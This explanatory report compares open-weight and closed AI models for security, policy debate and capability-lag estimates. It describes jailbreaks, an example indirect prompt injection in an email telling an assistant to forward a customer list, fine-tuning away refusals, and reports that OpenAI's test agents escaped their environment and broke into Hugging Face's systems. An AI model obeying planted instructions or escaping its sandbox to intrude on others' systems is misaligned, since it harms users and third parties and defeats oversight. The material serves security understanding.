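# Building on open-weight AI models: security risks and whether open models have caught up with closed ones

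## What open-weight models are and who secures them

A large language model is a program that answers written requests with text, computer code or commands to other software. Its abilities depend on its weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models now have trillions of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and change them or run the model. If a model is closed, its developer keeps the weights private and users can reach it only through a service the developer controls.

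Companies build products on both open-weight and closed models. The choice affects price, privacy, and who can protect the product and stop people from misusing the model. The developer of a closed model does much of this work, but with an open-weight model it falls to whoever runs the copy, who may not want to do it.

### Open weights, open source and closed models

Much of the industry loosely calls downloadable models "open source". *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) uses the phrase throughout, but explains that for AI it mostly means open weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data, code and documentation, on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them. Few developers do this. Meta, for example,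 releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without the training code.

The weights matter most for security, because running a model or stripping out its refusals doesn't require the training data. Without that data, though, builders can't check what went into the model.

Some arrangements fall between fully closed and fully open. For example, some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples) without handing over the weights. But developers can't take weights back once people have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b,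 which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

The main open-weight families in December 2026 are mostly Chinese. *China's GenAI race shifts to open source ecosystems* (Wang, 2026) lists Kimi from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek from the company of the same name, Qwen from Alibaba and GLM from Z.ai. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking tasks in Epoch AI's October ranking, *Open-weight models*. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is an American open-weight family. The leading closed families are Claude from Anthropic, GPT from OpenAI and Gemini from Google. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's general capability index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Google's recent model is Gemini 4 Neon. The open families trail the closed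 ones by some months.

That is close enough for commercial use. Xinhua's Korean-language article *中 오픈웨이트 모델, 글로벌 AI 핵심 기술로 부상* (2026) gives two American examples. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and the legal software firm Harvey trained Kimi K3 further to make Tenet, which completed about twice as many legal tasks as K3. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that a company can host an open-weight model privately, send no data back to the developer, and rely on a version that nobody else can alter or retire.

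### One request through a closed service

Suppose a travel agency sells an assistant that reads customers' emails and can change their bookings. A customer emails to ask for a different flight. The agency's application sends the email and instructions for handling it to a closed model over the internet.

The developer's servers first use the agency's key to identify its account, which lets the developer set limits and treat some customers differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, describes stricter limits on hacking requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. Anthropic went further in June, when it launched two versions of one model. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company offered Fable 5 to everyone but limited Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, to selected partners.

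An input classifier then examines the request. Anthropic's classifiers, which it calls "separate AI systems", look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. The flight email goes through to the main model, which drafts a reply and a command to change the booking. The model can refuse at this point if it was trained to. An output classifier may check the draft before it is sent. Developers run different numbers of these checks in different orders, and some also monitor the model's internal computations.

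Monitoring can catch misuse that a check on a single message would miss. OpenAI runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions whenever outside customers have it use tools, and for API customers, a suspicious action stops the task. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services, to find attacks spread over many requests.

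Finally, the command returns to the agency, whose own software changes the booking. So even here the developer doesn't run the application or the tools (the booking system, the mailbox, the customer database), which belong to the builder.

Whoever controls access to a model can also withdraw that access. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after the US government ordered it to do so under export-control rules. Anthropic later restored Fable 5, but builders who depended on either model had no say in these decisions.

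### The same request through a self-hosted stack

Now suppose the agency self-hosts, running an open-weight model on servers it owns or rents. The customer's email arrives at the same application, which passes it to a gateway. The gateway is software that checks which employee or program is calling, limits how often it may call, and keeps a log. It forwards the request to an inference server, the program that loads the weights into memory and computes the reply piece by piece. The reply comes back by the same route, and the application carries out any command it contains, using the agency's tools.

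The agency runs all of these parts. It may take the gateway and the inference server from other people's software projects, but it installs, configures and updates them itself. The stack has no input classifier, output classifier or misuse monitoring unless the agency adds them. The model's developer never receives the request. If the developer finds a flaw in the model, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make the agency install it.

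Many people who want to host an open-weight model themselves lack the hardware for the largest ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. The smaller of the two gpt-oss models, with roughly 20 billion parameters, fits on a good desktop computer.

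In the middle case, a third party hosts the open weights and sells access. Moonshot's difficulties show the demand for this. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other organisations serve the model on their own machines. To the travel agency, such a host looks much like a closed service, with an account, a key and a bill. The host can screen requests and ban customers, but a banned customer can go to another host or download the weights.

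| Part | Closed service | Open weights at a third-party host | Self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and tools | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Account check | Developer | Host | Builder, at the gateway |
| Input and output classifiers | Developer | Host, if it offers them, or builder | Builder, if it adds them |
| Inference server and weights | Developer | Host | Builder |
| Monitoring for misuse | Developer | Host, for its own customers | Builder, for its own users |
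| Power to withdraw the model | Developer, for everyone | Host, from its own service only | Builder, for its own copy only |

### Safeguards and the ways around them

A model-level safeguard is a protection that the developer trains into the weights. For example, a model may refuse to write working ransomware because its developer trained it on many examples of refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking prompts designed to defeat its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these safeguards are in the weights, a downloaded model comes with whatever refusals its developer trained into it.

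System-level safeguards, such as classifiers, usage monitoring and account bans, operate outside the model. Anthropic's diversion of hacking requests to an older model is one example. These safeguards don't come with downloaded weights. A builder who wants something similar can install a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not. In the agency's case, a guard model might label "give me the home address of the passenger in 14C" as not allowed, and the application would then not forward it to the main model.

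Different attackers have different ways past all this. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The examples Bengio and colleagues collect include putting the question in Morse code or splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

In agent hijacking, which the technical literature usually calls indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent (a model that can act through tools) will read. An email to the travel agency might contain a line in white type telling the assistant to forward the customer list to an outside address. Training also helps models resist these attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of them in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%. Despite this large improvement, about two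 in a thousand attacks of the same quality would still succeed, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing.

Safeguard removal means changing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Someone can do this to an open-weight model by downloading it and briefly training it on examples of such requests with helpful answers. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with safeguards disabled by fine-tuning. In several studies they cite, researchers also removed safeguards from closed models through the fine-tuning services that the developers sell, but those developers can inspect the training examples and close the user's account.

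### Risk to the builder and risk to others

Arguments about whether open-weight models are "secure" often run together two risks that have different victims.

One risk falls on the builder, whose product may be attacked through the model. The travel agency's attackers are outsiders who can send it text. They can't retrain the copy on the agency's server unless they have already broken in, which would be a more serious problem than losing the model's refusals. So safeguard removal does little for them. They want the bookings, refunds and passport numbers that the assistant can reach, and agent hijacking gets them those. Refusal training is a poor defence against hijacking because "forward this file to this address" is an ordinary office instruction, unlike a request for ransomware. A builder on a closed model faces the same threat, but the developer may have trained the model to resist hijacking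 and may be monitoring what it does. The builder still sets the permissions on the tools.

The other risk is to everyone else. A stranger can download the same model and use it to attack a hospital. This person controls the whole stack and will leave out the gateway, the guard model and the logs. They don't need to hijack the agent, because they can give it orders directly. The only remaining obstacle is the refusals the developer trained into the model, which is why safeguard removal matters so much here. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to remove them. When the UK AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

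Even if the travel agency secured its assistant perfectly or switched to Claude, the stranger would still have the file. This risk depends on what the developer decides when releasing the model, not on anything the agency does.

Keeping the risks apart also clears up some apparent disagreements, such as whether the content filters that developers sometimes publish alongside their weights are useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that users can trivially disable these filters, but that they still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that builders can put them into their products. The travel agency has every reason to keep such a filter, even though the stranger can delete it.

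The division isn't exact. As Casper and colleagues note, a builder who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose can unintentionally weaken its refusals. The builder's product may then give customers answers the original model would have withheld. Openness can also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and this should work even better when the target runs the same model they studied. An attacker who learns which open-weight model the travel agency uses can download it and test poisoned emails on it in private until one works, without using an account that someone could ban.

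## The main views on open models and security

The public argument about open weights is mostly about what strangers might do with a model they download, and only partly about businesses like the travel agency. It became a political fight in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Google and OpenAI signed later, which left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

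None of the people and institutions discussed below has called for a blanket ban on open-weight models. They disagree about how dangerous the newest models are and whether keeping weights private would help.

### Dangerous abilities without working protections

Anthropic's case begins with its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and calls the first model able to build sophisticated exploits by itself. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to take control of the software or access its data. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it gave the model only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

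Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers now have advanced cyber capabilities. Their report for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, examines the model that Z.ai released in August. GLM-5.3 can build exploits from start to finish, and simple tricks get past its refusals. They accept that defenders can use the model too, but conclude that its release has significantly strengthened malicious actors.

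In a post that Anthropic published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He opposes banning American businesses from using them, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the US has and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army.

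Open weights matter for his second fear, that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. To reduce that risk, he wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, in every country. He also wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The post doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. Presumably its developer would have to keep the weights private, at least until fixing the problem.

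Amodei's best argument is that open models could help attackers far more than defenders when it comes to pandemics, although supporters of these models often say that both sides benefit equally. He thinks a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. Software companies can sometimes send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but nothing comparable exists for a new virus.

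OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar warning about hacking on August 17 in *The Defender's Window*. Some weeks earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Brockman admits that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking ability. He adds that open-weight models are only a few months behind, and that one due at the end of August "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He doesn't name the model, but he links to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* points out.

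In the post, Brockman asks companies to defend themselves faster. He never asks for limits on open releases, though the post is sometimes read as an attack on them. The incident that prompted the post came from a closed developer's own agents, so it fits poorly with the idea that keeping weights private keeps people safe.

### Using the head start

The capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, treats this lag as time to prepare. If a closed model gains the ability to find a certain kind of flaw in March and open models gain it in August, defenders with access to the closed model have about five months to find and fix those flaws in their own systems. After that, attackers can use the same ability without anyone monitoring how they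 use it.

Like Anthropic, the institute warns bluntly that releasing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But it also relies on open weights for some of its own safety research, and it wants to balance the benefits against the risk by combining several partial protections. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, examines an open-weight model's safeguards and compares the model with closed ones released months earlier. Governments need such information to know how long they have to prepare.

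Brockman suggests using the time to give security teams an AI agent, point it first at systems exposed to the internet, and have it help fix what it finds. When he tried this on his personal website, ChatGPT found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. Hospital systems are usually more complex than a personal website, and may depend on old equipment that staff can't easily update.

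The security researcher Joshua Saxe accepts much of the case against open weights but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Anthropic's. Attackers who use a closed model must keep creating fake accounts, and the developer's logs may later reveal their methods and targets. Attackers who run an open model avoid both problems. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe writes that a gang can run GLM-5.2 on eight high-end chips "in a warehouse somewhere". Yet he thinks it was a mistake to withhold Mythos from most defenders. Mythos runs on servers where staff look for misuse around the clock, while nobody monitors a model running on a gang's own chips. He would give the best models to many defenders, even if some attackers got access too.

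The main weakness in the idea of a head start is that only people with access to the best closed models can use it. A company outside Project Glasswing gained little directly from Mythos Preview, although it benefited when someone inside the programme fixed software it used. A commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It advises preparing for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

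Anthropic doesn't reject any of this. In another open letter, reported in TagTeam's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, Anthropic, OpenAI and many other companies said that there is "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Anthropic argues that developers and governments should also try to keep that window open for longer.

### Openness as a protection

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, shared the July 24 letter on X, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* prints it in full. Its signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and can't easily trace modified versions, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders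 can't detect, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, they argue, many independent teams can look for problems and develop safeguards.

Huang had made the point more sharply a year earlier, telling an audience that if you want AI done safely, "you do it in the open", not "in a dark room" (Fortune, 2025). Amodei has called the comparison with open-source software a "red herring" because, he argues, language models are fundamentally opaque (Fortune, 2025, in a separate article).

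Both sides have a point about comparing open-weight models with open-source software. A programmer can find and correct a mistake in Linux, the open-source operating system, by reading its code, but nobody can find a mistake by reading a model's weights, which can be a trillion numbers. Researchers who have the weights can, however, do experiments that a closed service doesn't allow, such as retraining the model to look for hidden abilities. The comparison is weakest for repairs. A corrected version of Linux protects everyone who installs it, and honest users want to install it, but an attacker has no reason to install a model that refuses more requests.

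The July break-in at Hugging Face gave the signers a good example. When staff needed urgent help investigating it, their questions set off closed models' security filters, which are meant to stop attackers, so they used an open model instead, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Brockman responds that companies should apply for OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders before they need it. This would probably have helped, but it lets OpenAI decide who counts as a defender. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied to Brockman that defenders need both closed services and open models. Delangue (2026) sees the real danger as an imbalance of power and resources between attackers and defenders.

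One argument for open models is about who controls AI, and it doesn't depend on open models being safer. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason to support open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries that people who control access start to think of themselves as governing the technology as well as building it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he objects that "good intentions are not a governance system". Governments can concentrate power too. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could leave a few companies and US agencies in charge while the underlying weaknesses in computer systems go unrepaired.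 Such control can cut off every user, as the June order did when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5.

Amodei also fears concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian states. Open weights are only a partial remedy for concentrated power. Users can keep the models they have downloaded, but they still depend on a few companies, mostly Chinese, to train and publish new ones.

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that people have exaggerated the danger, because an attacker needs computing power and tools as well as a model's weights. Having an exploit also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Lambert cites a case in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computers of visitors who used Firefox. A criminal with the same exploit would still have to get victims to visit the site. In *Was I wrong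 about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his forecast that open models wouldn't cause unprecedented harm, though he now says he is nervous about it.

Z.ai's conduct suggests that it takes the danger more seriously than some of its defenders do. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for about two weeks of checks with selected security partners. It also limited the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users at first, KrASIA reported. To show the model's value for defence, it published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay gave the projects' maintainers some time, but two weeks is very short for fixing thousands of flaws. Restrictions on Z.ai's service also offer little protection once attackers can run the model elsewhere.

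### Deciding model by model

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues for "selective openness" instead of a choice between "open" and "closed". Under this approach, developers would publish weights only when evidence shows that they can keep the risks acceptably low.

At present each developer makes this judgement alone. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI handled gpt-oss in 2025. The company delayed the release, tested the model by training it to do harmful things, and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available. They find this sensible but inadequate. If each developer compares its model only with those already released, the acceptable level of danger rises with every release. OpenAI also had no outside oversight, and DeepSeek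 and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

Supporters of conditional release want common testing standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They also want to make society harder to attack, for instance through better screening of synthetic DNA orders. Their argument is partly political: people who value openness should want the tests, because one serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether.

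Stephen Casper of MIT, the lead author of the paper on open technical problems discussed earlier, holds a similar position. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) says it is hard to overstate the benefit of spreading power and enabling safety research. But anyone can remove a model's safeguards, so he thinks testers must have the weights and try to remove the safeguards themselves. Otherwise they learn only how the model behaves for an ordinary user, not how it could behave after an attacker modifies it. He also wants research on releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for problems before they give up control entirely.

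Amodei takes nearly the same position in his July post, where he says that test results should determine whether an open model is too risky. Anthropic and the Centre therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest, although Anthropic puts more weight on what it thinks the tests already show.

A harder problem is that tests can only measure what a model can do when it is tested. If someone discovers six months later how to get more capability out of the model, nobody can withdraw the weights. The rules would also have to cover developers in China, which Amodei thinks is possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Opponents worry about who would set the thresholds. Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, but if the threshold stays fixed while models improve, fewer and fewer useful models will be exempt.

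### The builder's choice

For a company like the travel agency, the dispute is about whether to buy a vendor's protections or keep control itself. The vendor has specialists who update classifiers and look for new attacks, which three people at a travel agency can't do. A bank or a hospital might manage more of this work, but it still wouldn't see the attacks on thousands of other customers that the vendor sees.

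A drawback of that view is that the vendor has to see the traffic. Under Anthropic's retention rule, for example, a customer's data stays on someone else's system for 30 days. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in an analysis of Amodei's proposals, says open models remain important for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing. A lawyer with a client's confidential papers may prefer a weaker model run in the office to a better one hosted elsewhere.

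Stable versions matter to builders too. If the agency has spent weeks checking that its assistant handles refunds correctly, it won't want a vendor to replace the model overnight. Brookings adds that a model running locally keeps working through a cloud outage, and that anyone can build a harness (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) for an open model. Amodei agrees that open weights give customers more control.

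### What each company has to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. Restrictions on open models would help both Anthropic and OpenAI, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules that keep out smaller rivals. Amodei denies this motive and notes that he opposes a ban that would have protected American AI companies. That is a fair point, but his proposals on chips and distillation would still slow Chinese competitors.

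OpenAI has interests on both sides. It earns its money from closed models, but it has also released the open-weight gpt-oss and signed the July letter. Brockman's post is partly an advertisement, since most of the tools it recommends are OpenAI's, although he also tells readers to look at competitors.

Nvidia sells the chips, so it has more customers and depends less on any one of them if thousands of organisations run their own models instead of renting a few companies' services. Huang also wants to sell advanced chips to China, which Amodei wants to prevent, so their dispute about openness is connected to one about exports. Amodei has compared such sales to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Jinju Hong of Digital Today reported that Huang called the comparison "madness". Huang says the future needs both open and closed models, according to Open Magazine's *Why NVIDIA's Jensen Huang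 wants AI to be more open*. Many closed models also run on Nvidia's chips.

Microsoft, which published the letter on its site (Microsoft, 2026), rents out servers on which customers can run open models. Meta has released its own open-weight models, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing such models. Z.ai benefits from attention, and KrASIA reports that its shares rose more than 2,000% between their January listing and late June as GLM-5.2 drew notice for approaching the leading American models.

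So every company's position fits its business, which is a reason to check their claims but not a way to tell who is right.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, including how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK institute's approach works only if the lag is long enough for defenders to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them. If open models match closed ones within weeks, the head start does little to help defenders, and the case for limiting releases is stronger.

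For builders, the more important question is how much harder an open stack is to secure. A small team that can install good equivalents of a vendor's protections gives up little by keeping control of its data and model versions. If it can't, it may be replacing its dependence on a vendor with a larger risk.

It is also unclear whether any safeguard can survive the release of the weights. If a model stayed harmless after determined retraining, most of Anthropic's objection would no longer apply, and developers could publish the model without giving up the benefits that Huang and Seger describe. Without such safeguards, anyone testing a model before release has to assume that attackers will be able to use all of its capabilities.

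The last question is whether wider access has led to more harm, and both Lambert's case and Anthropic's depend heavily on the answer. A rise in attacks after an open model's release wouldn't settle this, because closed models are improving at the same time and criminals use those too. Investigators would need to know which model the attackers used and whether they could have carried out the same attacks without it.

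## How far open models trail in general ability

To plan around the capability lag, defenders need to know roughly how long it is. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two months to about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April, trailed the closed models by two or eight months, depending on the method. Most of that difference comes from the choice of tests.

### From scores to months

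*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag as gap = D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the release date of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.1 had fallen just short of that on November 13, 2025, with 149.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also closed, passed Kimi K2.6's score on November 18 with about 153.5, which puts the open model five months behind.

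If Kimi K2.6's score were two points lower, its lag would jump from five months to more than eight, because GPT-5 had already reached 150.0 in August 2025. An error of that size is quite possible, since Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi's score. The best closed score rises in steps as new models are released, so a small change in an open model's score can move it from one step to another. Any lag quoted to the day is therefore much less certain than it looks.

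The lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it matches had changed. The lag at release matters most to defenders, because that is how long they had before anyone could download the ability. A company choosing a model today, like the travel agency, will care more about the current lag.

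Both figures measure how long ago closed models were as capable as open models are now. Open developers could need more or less time than that to match today's best closed model.

### The scale CAISI uses

A plain average of test scores is misleading if some tests are much harder than others or some models haven't taken all of them. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, deals with this with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for human exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions.

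CAISI assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit its full record of which models solved which tasks. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 used 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

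CAISI then sets the units so that a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. The same increase raises a 10% chance to about 53%, and a 91% chance to 99%. So a large difference in ability can produce a very small difference in scores when a task is easy for both models.

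More generally, a difference of d points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10 to the power d/400. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) scored it at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The weakness of this method is that it gives each model a single ability score. If an open model matches its closed rivals at mathematics but is much worse at long programming jobs, its score will fall between its levels in the two areas and represent neither well. The score also depends on how many tests of each kind are included. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to five areas (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics). That is reasonable, but someone who cares mainly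 about software would choose different weights and get a different estimate of the lag.

### The estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. In its May 2026 update, the average since January was four months and 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. I wouldn't read much into the extra month, given how uncertain each score is.

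CAISI found a much longer lag in May. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own published benchmark results would put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

A comparison across 17 benchmarks from the first half of 2026 helps explain how both could be true. It measures how long after the first closed model an open model reached each of a series of scores, usually set five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached them 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such cases, open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight whose questions are private.

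The shortest estimates come from the Intelligence Index, a composite of about ten tests that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) maintains. yaroslavvb used the index as it stood on June 17 to calculate a lag of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the smallest on record, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. The largest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and its lag depends heavily on who measured it:

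| Method | Closest closed model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own account of its coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb, from the Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About six months |

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's own tests of programming, web research and office work. GLM-5.2 outscored GPT-5.2, which had been released six months earlier. This fits CAISI's result, but it shows only that the lag was at most six months, because GLM-5.2 may also have matched some later closed models.

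### Why the methods disagree

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much depends on the test:

| Test | Task | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Yes | 74.5 | 83.0 |
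| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 41.7 | 80.1 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 on GPQA, slightly below GLM-5.2, but the difference is smaller than the margin of error. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and hasn't published, Mythos Preview scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2.

GPQA is saturated, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer separate them. A lag computed from a saturated test is mostly noise, because a few lucky answers can change which closed model an open model appears to match. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA from its index in September for this reason.

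A different problem, contamination, occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so that the model partly remembers what it should be working out. Developers can also train on tasks that closely imitate a public test without using its questions. Even a developer who does neither can publish only the results that look best. CAISI guarded against this last problem by fixing its list of tests before it saw any results. V4 Pro scored well below GPT-5.5 on two tests that were not in DeepSeek's own report. It scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, and 46% against 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose questions only a few outsiders may have seen.

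Contamination alone is too simple an explanation for the difference between public and private tests. PortBench is also harder than GPQA and takes many more steps, so GLM-5.2 might do badly on it even if no developer had trained on a public test. Even on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, Mythos Preview leads by 14 points.

Some testing errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which can introduce small faults that are hard to spot. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published GPQA score. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were also 5 to 10% lower without a particular prompt that Z.ai supplied. In addition, OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which could inflate closed models'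 scores.

Contamination only makes the lag look shorter, but distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can actually shorten it, because the student model acquires some of the teacher's ability. Distillation can't remove the lag, since nobody can distil a model before getting access to it. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks distillation probably explains much of how open developers keep up, but that it matters less as more training consists of trial and error on practice tasks. He expects open models to stay six to nine months behind.

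Two months later, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) added that the market for those practice tasks also helps companies that trail the leaders. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new tasks, and the trailing companies, often Chinese, buy the same tasks later at a steep discount. This keeps open models close in areas where such tasks exist, above all programming. Training data is harder to get in accounting, law or health care, and Lambert expects open models to struggle more there.

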